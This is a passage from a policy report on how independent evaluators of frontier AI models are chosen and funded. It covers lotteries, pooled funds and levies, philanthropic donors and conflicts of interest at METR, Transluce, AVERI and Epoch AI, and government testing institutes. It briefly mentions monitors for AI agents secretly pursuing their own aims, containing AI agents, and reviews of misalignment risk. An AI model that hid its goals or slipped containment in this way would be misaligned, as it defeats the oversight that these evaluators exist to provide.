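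A random draw limits the damage because, once an evaluator is on the list, no official decides which developer it gets. A simple pass mark is safer than a ranking because, if only the two or three highest-rated evaluators entered the draw, the agency could decide the outcome by slightly changing their scores. Publishing the ratings would let outsiders compare them with the evaluators' reports, and back-checks would provide evidence of accuracy that does not depend on an official's opinion of what counts as good reasoning.

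Who runs the draw also matters. In Sicily, city councils draw their own auditors, and Vannutelli notes that this carries a higher risk of wrongdoing than the national system. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments could appoint the board of a body overseeing AI auditors, with many members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. That would make it harder for any one government to capture the body, but setting it up would take much longer.

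### Developers' secrets

An assigned evaluator might handle an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, and a thief who stole that model could use it to plan an attack. The evaluator would also learn the developer's trade secrets, and two years later it could be assigned to a competitor. Rotation increases the risk of leaks because more organisations learn each developer's secrets. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that shared auditors raise concerns about information passing between companies.

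Much of this risk exists no matter who chooses the evaluator, and the protections are largely the same. Anthropic would require evaluators to maintain security in proportion to the access they receive. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluators working on monitored company devices or in the developer's offices. They also describe "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but stay out of decisions where that material could create a conflict. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tested software that lets the developer and evaluator hide their material from each other, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

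The agency should check an evaluator's security before adding it to the list, so that a developer cannot raise security concerns only when it dislikes the evaluator drawn. A developer should still be able to report new problems, such as a recent breach at the evaluator, but the agency must decide whether they justify a new draw. A developer that could refuse an evaluator on security grounds without giving evidence would in practice have the free refusal that raised the chance of a lenient evaluator from 20% to 36%.

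## Pooled funds and levies paid by developers

Even when a public body chooses an evaluator by lot, a developer that pays the evaluator directly can dispute the bill or offer extra work if it likes the evaluator's reports. A pooled fund puts an administrator between them, who collects contributions from several parties and pays the evaluators. Contributions required by a law or rule are a levy. The Gujarat trial used a central pool but not a levy, so it provides little evidence about how companies behave when they have to contribute.

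### How pooling weakens one developer's influence

Pooling spreads the cost of offending a developer across all the evaluators. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are five developers and five evaluators, and that each developer's future business is worth $3 million. Without a fund, each evaluator has one client and could lose the full $3 million by offending it. If a fund chooses the evaluators and divides the work equally among them, an offended developer can withdraw only its own $3 million, which would cost each evaluator $600,000.

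The earlier model of incentives needs a small change. Let V now be the future income that an evaluator expects from the fund, s the developer's share of all contributions, and w the amount by which a harsh report raises the chance that the developer withdraws. As before, p and R are the chance and the cost of exposure. The evaluator gains by softening its report when:

**w × s × V > p × R**

With 0.4 for w and the earlier figure of $0.5 million for p × R, a harsh report has these expected costs:

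- $0.24 million if it offends one of five equal contributors (0.4 × 0.2 × $3 million)
- $1.08 million if it offends a contributor that supplies 90% of the fund
- $1.2 million if it offends all five contributors, which is as much as without a fund

Only the first of these is less than $0.5 million, so pooling removes the incentive to soften only in that case. On these figures, no contributor could safely supply more than about 42% of the money, which rules out a fund with just two contributors. The fund also needs several evaluators. If one evaluator did all the work, its V would be $15 million, and offending a single contributor would again cost it $1.2 million.

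A pooled fund protects an evaluator that criticizes one company much better than one that criticizes the whole industry. An evaluator could offend all the contributors by finding that no developer can reliably contain its AI agents, or by adopting a stricter method that lowers every model's result. A levy offers more protection because developers cannot lawfully stop paying, though they can still lobby for a lower rate.

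### The AI Assessment Fund

In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed that frontier developers create an AI Assessment Fund. They modeled it on the TÜV, Germany's system of independent safety inspection. After a boiler explosion at a brewery killed someone in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding, which philanthropists could add to.

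Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI development to a fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund, rather than the company being tested, would select and pay the assessors (Koivula and Tlaie's term for evaluators). Eligible assessors would need good internal security and a record in red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They would use methods from an approved list, which could change as the technology does. A second person would check important work, and assessors would rotate between companies after a set period.

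Assessors would also have a protected channel for reporting attempted interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. This is valuable because a developer can punish an assessor without reducing its fee, for example by answering questions slowly. But a voluntary fund would have few sanctions. Expelling a company would end its obligation to contribute. The fund could publish the company's name, but fines would require a law.

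Koivula and Tlaie estimate that each top company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, which they compare to the average audit fees of large American listed companies. The estimate is 0.05% of a company's total capital spending, which they put at $19 billion to $100 billion. However, the contribution would depend only on the part of that spending that goes into developing general-purpose AI. A company that also builds data centres for its customers' ordinary software would owe less than the estimate, and its accountants would have some freedom to decide how much less.

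The rate yields $500,000 for every $1 billion of spending. A company that spent $200 billion in 2026 would owe $100 million, and five such companies would owe $500 million in total. If the same rate applied to all AI development spending, a company that spent $10 billion over three years, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a "very large" developer, would owe about $1.7 million a year.

Koivula and Tlaie like that the fund would grow automatically with the industry. This would at least save the administrator from asking for more money every year. But a developer that doubles its data centres does not need twice as much testing, and the supply of qualified evaluators cannot double in a year. The levy rate should be set to match a yearly budget, or the fund could collect far more than it can usefully spend.

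### The AI Safety Fund

The nearest existing case is much smaller. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page describes a fund of more than $10 million, established in October 2023. Its contributors are four developers (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four philanthropic partners (the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn). At the rate Koivula and Tlaie suggest, a single company with $20 billion of eligible spending would pay $10 million every year.

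The AI Safety Fund makes research grants; it does not hire evaluators to assess a particular developer's model before release. It made its first grants in 2024 and has supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* presents as a way to find out whether a model could help someone do dangerous virology. In December 2025, the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 more recipients, who shared over $5 million, an average of about $450,000 each. They included the contractor Faculty, for automated attacks on models' biological safeguards, and a University of Illinois team studying the cybersecurity risks of AI agents. More than 100 groups or individuals had submitted proposals.

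Apollo Research also received a grant, to build monitors that detect AI agents secretly pursuing their own aims. OpenAI contributed to the fund, and Apollo has tested OpenAI's models, although it otherwise refuses grants from organisations whose models it tests. The grant is defensible because OpenAI's money was pooled with that of seven other contributors before it reached Apollo. It also shows that pooling can make developers' money acceptable to an evaluator that would refuse it from any one of them.

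The fund's administration has become less independent. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran it until June 2025, when Meridian announced that it was closing. The Forum has managed the fund directly since then. A month after the announcement, Koivula and Tlaie cited Meridian's role as a precedent for their own fund. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow research projects that address urgent obstacles to progress in AI safety. That may be a good use of a small sum, but an industry body should not inherit a fund that pays for assessments of its members. The founding documents of such a fund should specify who takes over if the administrator closes.

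### Proposals for a larger fund

Anthropic recommends government or pooled funding for evaluators, and lists a common industry fund among the extra safeguards that a law could include. It does not give a rate, an administrator or a method of sharing the cost, or specify whether developers would have to contribute. The stated aim is for evaluators to remain "financially independent of any given developer". A fund could achieve that, but evaluators would still depend on developers as a group. This independence would do little good unless evaluators were also assigned to developers.

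Kalkar and colleagues have published a much fuller design for a compulsory fund. One body would decide which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed administrator would collect the money and select, assign and pay the evaluators. Neither developers nor evaluators could help govern the administrator. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, and independent auditors would check its accounts each year.

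Evaluators would bid for each assessment by submitting a test plan. A committee would first reject plans that were technically inadequate or insecure, then compare the costs of the rest. This order matters because price competition had led Gujarat's auditors to skip measurements. The administrator would pay the evaluator as it completed agreed stages of the work. Evaluators would earn no extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. A developer could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of skill, but could not choose the replacement.

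Kalkar and colleagues would also reserve part of the fund for repeating evaluations, investigating incidents and retesting models. Neither the contributors nor the original evaluator could veto this work. Reserving money for it is one of the design's best features, because such checks are easy to drop when they have no budget of their own. Other parts of the fund would pay for new evaluators, shared methods, public reporting and administration.

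A weakness is that the administrator, despite having its own governors, would operate under the body that approves evaluators. A government that captured that body could exclude critics from the approved list and also pressure the administrator. Complete separation would be safer, but it would require another institution in a field with few people to staff one.

### What to base a levy on

How the cost is divided affects who pays and how developers behave. Suppose two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, must together raise $50 million a year. Alder is an old technology company that owns its data centres and spends $90 billion a year on them. Birch rents most of its computing power and has $10 billion of capital spending. Birch earns $30 billion from AI, compared with Alder's $20 billion. Alder uses 6 × 10²⁶ computing operations to train its models that year, and Birch uses 4 × 10²⁶.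 Alder needs two evaluations and Birch, which releases models more often, needs eight.

| Basis of the levy | Alder pays | Birch pays | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $45m | $5m | Renting computing power instead of owning it |
| AI revenue | $20m | $30m | Keeping powerful models for internal use |
| Training compute | $30m | $20m | Training more efficiently, or under-reporting |
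| Equal shares | $25m | $25m | Staying just too small to be covered |
| Charge per evaluation | $10m | $40m | Having fewer evaluations |

Capital spending is easy to find in company accounts but is a poor measure of how much AI a company develops. If Birch rented its computing power from Alder, Alder would pay a higher levy whenever Birch trained a larger model.

Revenue reflects ability to pay, and politicians have already proposed taxing AI companies on it. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a proposal in the US House to tax AI companies on revenue or on tokens, the small units of text that models process. The tax would pay for jobs if AI caused mass unemployment. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* describes a proposal by the head of a French AI company for a revenue levy on AI providers in Europe, which would fund culture. Neither proposal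 would fund evaluators. For safety testing, revenue has the drawback that a developer earns nothing directly from a model it keeps to itself, even if that model is its most dangerous. Profit would be a worse basis for a levy, because a developer can lose money while training a very capable model.

Training compute is the measure most closely connected to what a model can do. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so developers will need to track their compute anyway. But they have good commercial reasons to keep the exact figures secret, and an inspector would have to check those figures. The measure would also miss a capable model whose developer had found a way to train it with less compute.

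Equal shares are the simplest to administer and the hardest to manipulate, but they are harsh on small companies. A charge per evaluation is probably the worst choice, even though it matches the cost of the work most closely. Birch could save $5 million by presenting a new model as a minor update, and every developer would have a reason to resist an extra test.

A better base would be total spending on AI development. The US House version of the FRONTIER Act already defines such spending to include amounts that a company pays or incurs, however its accountants classify them, so renting computing power would count as much as buying it. The definition also includes spending on security and evaluation, which a levy should exclude so that developers do not pay more for being careful.

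The choice of base also affects evaluators' independence. If the base were capital spending, Alder would supply 90% of the fund, and the administrator would have to take its complaints very seriously. A rule could limit each contributor to 40% of the total once there are at least three, which on the earlier figures is just low enough for pooling to work. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, counts roughly five companies in the bill's top tier. That is enough for such a limit, but one or two mergers could make it much harder to meet.

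### Free-riding and competition law

A developer that stays out of a voluntary fund can still benefit from the tests the fund pays for and any public confidence it creates. If one of five equal contributors leaves, it saves its entire contribution, but the fund shrinks by only a fifth. The other members then have a reason to leave too.

The evidence from AI so far is consistent with this worry. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have promised the US government to engage an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have contributed to the AI Safety Fund, but the Forum does not list the other three (Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) as contributors. Each company hires its own auditor under the promise, which is voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish. Because all six companies agreed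 to the same deadline, this was a good opportunity to create a joint fund.

Members could reduce free-riding by pledging to contribute only if a certain number of others do. Governments could also buy AI services only from companies that contribute. These measures might be enough to start a fund, but a compulsory levy is the only complete solution, because a company could still leave a voluntary fund when an evaluator found something serious.

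Pooling also raises a competition law question because the contributors are rivals. If they jointly set evaluators' fees or agreed not to use a strict evaluator, they could be acting as a buyers' cartel. The administrator would also learn each developer's release plans, which would be valuable to its rivals. Koivula and Tlaie argue that an independent non-profit administrator would help with such concerns. It would, provided that contributors never see one another's plans and have no vote on fees or the choice of evaluators. A statute that required the payments and described the administrator's powers would give everyone more certainty.

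### Control of the board and threats to withdraw

Developers that lose control over an evaluator's fee may regain it through the fund's board. They can give useful advice about the skills a test requires or the security of an unreleased model. But if they held a majority on the board, they could define eligibility to exclude their critics. Kalkar and colleagues are right that developers should advise without voting. They point to the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and motor vehicle manufacturers. Its independent committees evaluate projects separately from the sponsors.

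*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites a September report in The Information that the three companies planned an industry standards body without government oversight. It would resemble FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, and could certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. If a pooled fund paid only auditors certified by this body, even an independent administrator would have to choose from a list that the developers controlled.

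Contributors can also threaten to leave. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts removed from the company's platforms, has some protection against this. Meta placed $130 million in an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years, so it cannot take the money back after an embarrassing decision. The trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta for further payments.

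An evaluation fund could also use a trust and collect several years' contributions in advance. This would protect current evaluators from developers withholding payment, though that threat would return as the money ran low. Developers might stagger their contributions so that at most one came up for renewal each year. A levy is stronger because the state can sue a company that does not pay, as with the fees that American listed companies owe to the board overseeing their auditors.

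### Costs for small firms and customers

Large developers would probably pass some of a levy on to their customers, but the amounts would be small. Alder and Birch together earn $50 billion from AI, so a $50 million fund would cost them 0.1% of that revenue. If the two developers passed on the whole cost evenly, a small business that spends $10,000 a year on their services would pay $10 more.

The danger to smaller developers is more serious. If five companies split the $50 million equally, one with $500 million in yearly revenue would pay 2% of that revenue. A threshold would protect companies below it, but any company that crossed it would suddenly have to pay. Charging only on spending above the threshold would avoid this. Kalkar and colleagues would eventually ask companies that merely use AI to contribute too, since their fund would also cover evaluations of ordinary AI products. If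 a fund covers only frontier models, there is little reason to charge hospitals or schools.

### Legal authority for a levy

A regulator needs clear legal authority to collect a levy and to choose the formula. The European Union learned this with the Digital Services Act, under which the European Commission charges large online platforms a yearly fee to cover the cost of supervising them. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Meta and TikTok challenged fees set at 0.05% of their worldwide net income, arguing that the calculation method produced disproportionate amounts.

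The companies won in September 2025, when the General Court annulled the Commission's decisions about them. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), the Commission should have set out its method of counting users in a delegated act, a more formal kind of rule, rather than in those decisions. The General Court found no error in the duty to pay and gave the Commission up to 12 months to correct the procedure. A levy for AI evaluation would face the same sort of challenge, especially if it depended on a figure as disputable as training compute. The law should therefore state who pays, what the levy is based on and what its upper limit is.

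No jurisdiction appears to have enacted a levy that pays independent evaluators of frontier models. New York has come closest with the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the act, frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the law. The act does not specify the basis for dividing the cost, so the state's Department of Financial Services will presumably have to decide. A developer that fails to pay can owe a penalty equal to its unpaid share, on top of any other liability.

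The money will pay for a regulatory office, not for evaluators. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the contributions were not in earlier versions of the bill. As introduced, the bill would have required large developers to retain outside auditors, but legislators removed that duty. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois does require an audit. Together, New York's levy and Illinois's audit requirement provide most of what a state would need for a pooled fund, except a rule that someone other than the developer chooses the auditor.

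Congress is moving away from such levies. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, compares the bill with an earlier draft. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for three years and given the government wider powers to charge fees. The FRONTIER Act authorises no specific sum and allows only registration fees, so the Under Secretary could not create an evaluation levy by regulation.

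The bill could also undermine New York's levy. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists New York's law among the targets of the bill's limits on state regulation. Even if developers still had to contribute, the state might have few obligations left to administer and so little to charge for. Congress could make up for this by letting the Under Secretary collect the cost of IVO assessments from the very large developers and pay the IVOs directly.

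## Evaluators funded by philanthropy

Foundations and wealthy individuals pay for some of the best-known independent testing of frontier models. Their grants cover the evaluator's staff and computing power, and the developer gets the evaluation free. The evaluator therefore has no developer fees to lose by writing a harsh report, but the developer keeps whatever control it had over the choice of evaluator, access to the model and publication of the results.

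Donors have more influence when they fund a specific project, because they choose the subject, though not the result. With general support, the evaluator chooses its own subjects. Epoch AI has received both kinds of grant from Coefficient Giving. A $2.74 million grant in March 2026 paid for a public tracker of data centres, and the large grant of October 2026 was general support.

### METR's rule on employees' donations

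METR refuses money from AI companies. Its *Why donate?* also rules out donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier developers. The words "at the direction of" matter because many wealthy people give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that formally owns the money but normally follows the account holder's wishes. Without those words, an Anthropic employee could put shares into such a fund and ask the charity to send METR the proceeds.

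The rule used to be looser. In a fundraising post that appears to date from 2025, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding. By August 2026, METR's page on the donation site Every.org carried the complete ban. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a financial profile, puts METR's 2025 revenue at $13.6 million, so the old rule would have allowed almost $6.8 million from people whose employers METR was testing.

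As worded, the ban does not cover former employees who kept their shares, or investors in AI companies. METR's conflict-of-interest policy is broader, but it concerns staff, not donors. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Under METR's test, quoted by Bak-Coleman (2026) in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the people concerned contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is good because it can catch friendships and past jobs as well as shares, but its weakness is that METR applies it to itself.

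### Where other organisations draw the line

Transluce, the non-profit lab that is assessing OpenAI from the inside, accepts donations from AI developers' employees, which METR now refuses. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, updated in November 2026, reports that Anthropic employees supplied 32% of its 2025 revenue and OpenAI employees 6%, all as unrestricted donations. It had taken nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations. Transluce refuses any funding that gives the funder editorial control, and it bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

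These gifts are less worrying than a contract with Anthropic would be, because individual employees generally don't decide whether their company invites an evaluator back. But they create an odd conflict of interest, since almost a third of Transluce's 2025 revenue came from the staff of one of OpenAI's main competitors. An OpenAI executive who disliked Transluce's findings could point this out. Transluce's policy is to disclose funding from competitors' employees alongside its results, which at least lets readers judge.

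The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) also accepts donations from developers' current and former employees, though not from executives. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 to promote auditing and develop standards for it. AVERI does not conduct audits itself. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Its funders included Coefficient Giving, Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer that writes standards for AI systems. The insurer could gain business if audits became common, so donors can have commercial interests even without a stake in a developer.

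Epoch AI takes donations and also does paid work for developers. Its clients have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and the work has ranged from model evaluations to the FrontierMath benchmark. It gets most of its money from grants and donations, so it could probably afford to lose any one of these clients. Losing Coefficient Giving would be much harder to afford, because that funder has supplied about $47.8 million of the roughly $50 million in donations for which Epoch AI has published amounts since June 2022.

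### Donations beside developers' spending

These sums are large for a non-profit but small for a developer. In September 2026, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Anthropic's share is at least $200 million a year on average, or about $550,000 a day. The table compares Anthropic's share with the money available to donor-funded organisations.

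| Donor-funded budget or grant | Amount | Days of Anthropic's planned spending |
|---|---|---|
| METR's expenses in 2025 | $8.2 million | 15 |
| AVERI's target for two years | $13 million | 24 |
| METR's three main research programmes, 2026 | about $15 million | 27 |
| Coefficient Giving's October 2026 grant to Epoch AI | $22.7 million | 41 |

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) asked donors for around $5 million for each of METR's programmes. Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, so the bigger budget comes with much closer commercial ties. In the announcement, Anthropic repeated its preference for pooled or government funding, but noted that neither existed yet.

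The difference hurts evaluators most on pay. AVERI's target works out at about $460,000 per staff member per year, which has to cover all costs, including salaries and rent. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's recruiting to some degree, because METR competes for researchers with AI companies whose pay was "skyrocketing".

Philanthropists have more money for AI than evaluators receive. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) cites two public-interest funds: Current AI, which opened with $400 million, and Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that pledged $500 million over five years. The paper argues that such initiatives pay to raise awareness of AI's problems but neglect the verification of actual systems.

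### Donors with money and friends in AI companies

Several critics argue that donor-funded evaluators are not really independent because their donors are too close to the companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) flatly concludes that it is not. Gyges writes that Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic and that several prominent METR employees used to hold prominent roles there.

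METR has disclosed some of the ties. Its 2025 staff page *Holden Karnofsky* lists Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), as an unpaid adviser, and discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR also discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

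Money that may have reached METR through the research organisation RAND is harder to trace. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with RAND, of which METR would get about $17 million. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, then gave RAND $10 million over three years for its work on Canary, according to the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*. The grant text names only RAND as the recipient. Gyges alleges that METR's recent funding includes $10 million of Coefficient Giving's money that came through RAND, and suspects that the donor intended this, but concedes that the intention can't be proved. Impala's profile reports that no single source supplied half or more of METR's revenue in 2025. If that is right, METR cannot have received the whole $10 million from RAND that year,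 though it could have received part of it, or more later.

In a broadly worded attack on social media, Bass (2026) goes further and says METR is on Anthropic's payroll. Bass claims that Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic shares, and that METR cannot afford to let the shares lose value.

Even if the figure is correct, the effect on an evaluator's budget would be small. If a harsh report lowered the value of those shares by 2%, or $140 million, and the foundation gave away 5% of its assets each year, its yearly giving would fall by $7 million. An evaluator that received 1% of that giving would lose $70,000 a year, less than 1% of what METR spent in 2025. The foundation would lose far more, so the realistic danger is that a donor with shares pressures an evaluator or quietly declines to renew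 a grant. None of the critics offers evidence that a donor has done this to METR. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving appears on METR's published list of supporters, which is incomplete.

Bak-Coleman makes a better version of the argument that does not depend on anyone's motives. He asks how people would feel if a charity with ties to BP and Shell supported the groups inspecting those companies. He expects defenders to reply that donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, or that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the public will judge the structure, and may reasonably distrust it even if everyone in it behaves well. This seems right about legitimacy, because an evaluator whose findings a government plans to rely on has to convince people who have never met its staff.

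The evaluators answer their critics mainly with disclosure, and METR's critics rely heavily on what METR itself has published. Gyges also proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. This would be cheap and would fix the main weakness of METR's own test.

### Donors' opinions and grants that end

A donor with no shares in any developer can still have strong opinions about AI. Many of these donors belong to or overlap with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has spent heavily on preventing an AI catastrophe. Kalkar and colleagues write that evaluators can manage financial conflicts through disclosure and recusal, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain.

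Philanthropic funding is most likely to affect which questions evaluators ask. METR concentrates on whether people could lose control of AI systems, and donors who share that concern support it. A foundation mainly worried about fraud or discrimination would fund different tests. This does not make METR's results wrong, but if evaluators have only a few like-minded funders, they could measure some dangers very carefully and hardly look at others.

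Critics disagree about the direction of the bias. Gyges expects METR to be too gentle with Anthropic, while Bass argues that the same network profits both from Anthropic's success and from public alarm about AI. If Bass were right, both reassuring and frightening reports would fit the theory, so it is of little use for judging any particular report. A better test is whether an evaluator publishes results that its donors would not have hoped for. METR has done so at least once, when its randomised trial found that experienced software developers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. That result was awkward for anyone who wanted evidence that AI was accelerating rapidly.

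Grants also end. Suppose an evaluator with a yearly budget of $10 million publishes something that makes a donor 20 percentage points less likely to renew. The expected loss is $1.9 million a year if the donor supplies 95% of the budget, but $200,000 if it supplies 10%. METR, which has a wide range of supporters, is therefore better protected than Epoch AI, which relies on one. A donor can also leave for reasons unrelated to the evaluator, such as a new strategy or a fall in the stock market, and the evaluator may then have to dismiss staff it took years to find.

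### What donors' money has made possible

Philanthropy has been good at starting organisations before any customer or government would pay for them. The Audacious Project, a collaborative funding scheme, gave METR its first large institutional funding. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits donors with helping it hire new researchers and an experienced chief operating officer. In the same period, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which none of the four developers involved would likely have commissioned without a right of approval.

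Donors have also paid for findings that developers probably did not want. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". As with METR's spring review, Anthropic had a veto but redacted nothing. The following month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

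METR published that judgement as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported another METR finding from the same day, that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is weaker evidence of METR's independence than the finding about the threshold, which could only embarrass the company, because it might have pleased investors.

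Philanthropic funding did not, however, give METR the right to publish all its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster, which may well be true. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that they depended on redacted material, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

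METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with developers. It says that in the Frontier Risk Report it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies, and objected to relatively few redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, and any careful author drops weak claims, but METR chose what to drop partly to keep access.

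### Why donations could not support a compulsory system

If a law required five developers to undergo outside evaluation on the scale that Anthropic plans with Accenture, at $200 million a year each, the total cost would be $1 billion a year. That is ten times the average yearly amount that Humanity AI has pledged for all its work. Even a tenth of that cost would be more than seven times METR's 2025 revenue. Gyges similarly notes that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands.

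People who support independent evaluation have doubts too. Apollo Research wants evaluators to be paid fairly. Brundage, whose institute depends on donations, told Kahn that accounting and testing firms or new companies could do the audits, and that insurers, investors and business customers might demand them. That would bring in far more money, but if the developer hired the auditor, it would again be paying the fees that donations were meant to replace.

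A more basic problem than the shortage of money is that a government can legally require a developer to undergo an evaluation every year but cannot require a foundation to pay for one. If a large donor withdrew, developers would either break the law through no fault of their own or have to pay the evaluators themselves at short notice. Donors are better suited to paying for work that neither a developer nor a regulator is likely to commission, such as uninvited tests of released models and rechecks of the official evaluators' work.

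## Government institutes that test models themselves or pay others to

A government can pay for evaluation out of taxes every year, whereas a foundation can end its grants whenever it likes. The government can employ its own testers, have them work jointly with contractors, or give grants and contracts to outside evaluators. The evaluator then needs no money from the developer. But the developer may still decide who gets access to an unreleased model, and the evaluator may start to worry about displeasing ministers.

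### Criteria for choosing who does the work

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, describes these three options and a fourth, in which AI companies write the tests themselves. The paper is mainly about developing evaluations, which means choosing a danger, writing tasks that would reveal it, and finding ways to make a model show its full ability. Developing tests overlaps with running them, because an evaluator often needs to know how a test was built to interpret the result.

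Developing tests in-house keeps information secure and can draw on classified material, but it is expensive and does little to build expertise outside government. Working with contractors adds their specialist knowledge but takes more coordination. Grants let several groups try different approaches and replicate one another's work, though officials have less control over quality. AI companies have plenty of expertise and the best access to their own models, but they have an obvious interest in an easy test.

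To choose between these options, Thurnherr and colleagues first ask who could do the work, and then which of them is most suitable. Four of their criteria concern the risk: how rare the necessary expertise is, whether the work needs classified information, how urgent it is, and whether the people writing the test have good reason to prevent the harm. Four more concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, what it costs, what technical skills it takes, and how easily someone else can verify that it works. Ease of verification matters a great deal for outsourcing, because officials can buy a test from a group whose incentives they don't fully trust if they can check that the test works.

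Some contributors to the memo worked at Apollo Research and SecureBio, which could benefit from more public grants, and another worked at the UK institute. The criteria still seem sensible, and they support keeping some tests inside government.

Stein and colleagues studied nine audit regimes in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and medical software. They first consider an audit's "criticality", which is higher if the possible harm to outsiders is severe, the risk is poorly understood, the evidence is sensitive, or a company's claims are expensive to check. For critical audits, they would put independence first and use a public body or auditors it appoints. For less critical ones, they would give more weight to efficiency and consider who already has the staff, skills and access.

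In aviation, public bodies help to write the rules, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, which are numerous and less dangerous, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under a public body's supervision. Stein and colleagues conclude that governments should take part directly in AI tests that need deeper access than an ordinary user has. Private auditors under public oversight could handle simple benchmarks and most audits of a company's governance and security.

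The comparison is useful evidence of what governments usually do, but Stein and colleagues did not measure whether the regimes worked. They also roughly estimated how many people a public body would need. To do this, they scaled the number of audit staff in several American regimes to an industry with $25 billion in revenue, the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024.

| American audit regime | Public staff, scaled to a $25 billion industry |
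|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 100–200 |
| Company accounts | Fewer than 30 |

Scaling by revenue is crude, but another of their assumptions leads to a similar answer. They expect that gathering the evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen people. If an institute had to test five developers at once for the four risks in Anthropic's proposed framework, it would need up to 5 × 4 × 12 = 240 people.

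### The UK AI Security Institute

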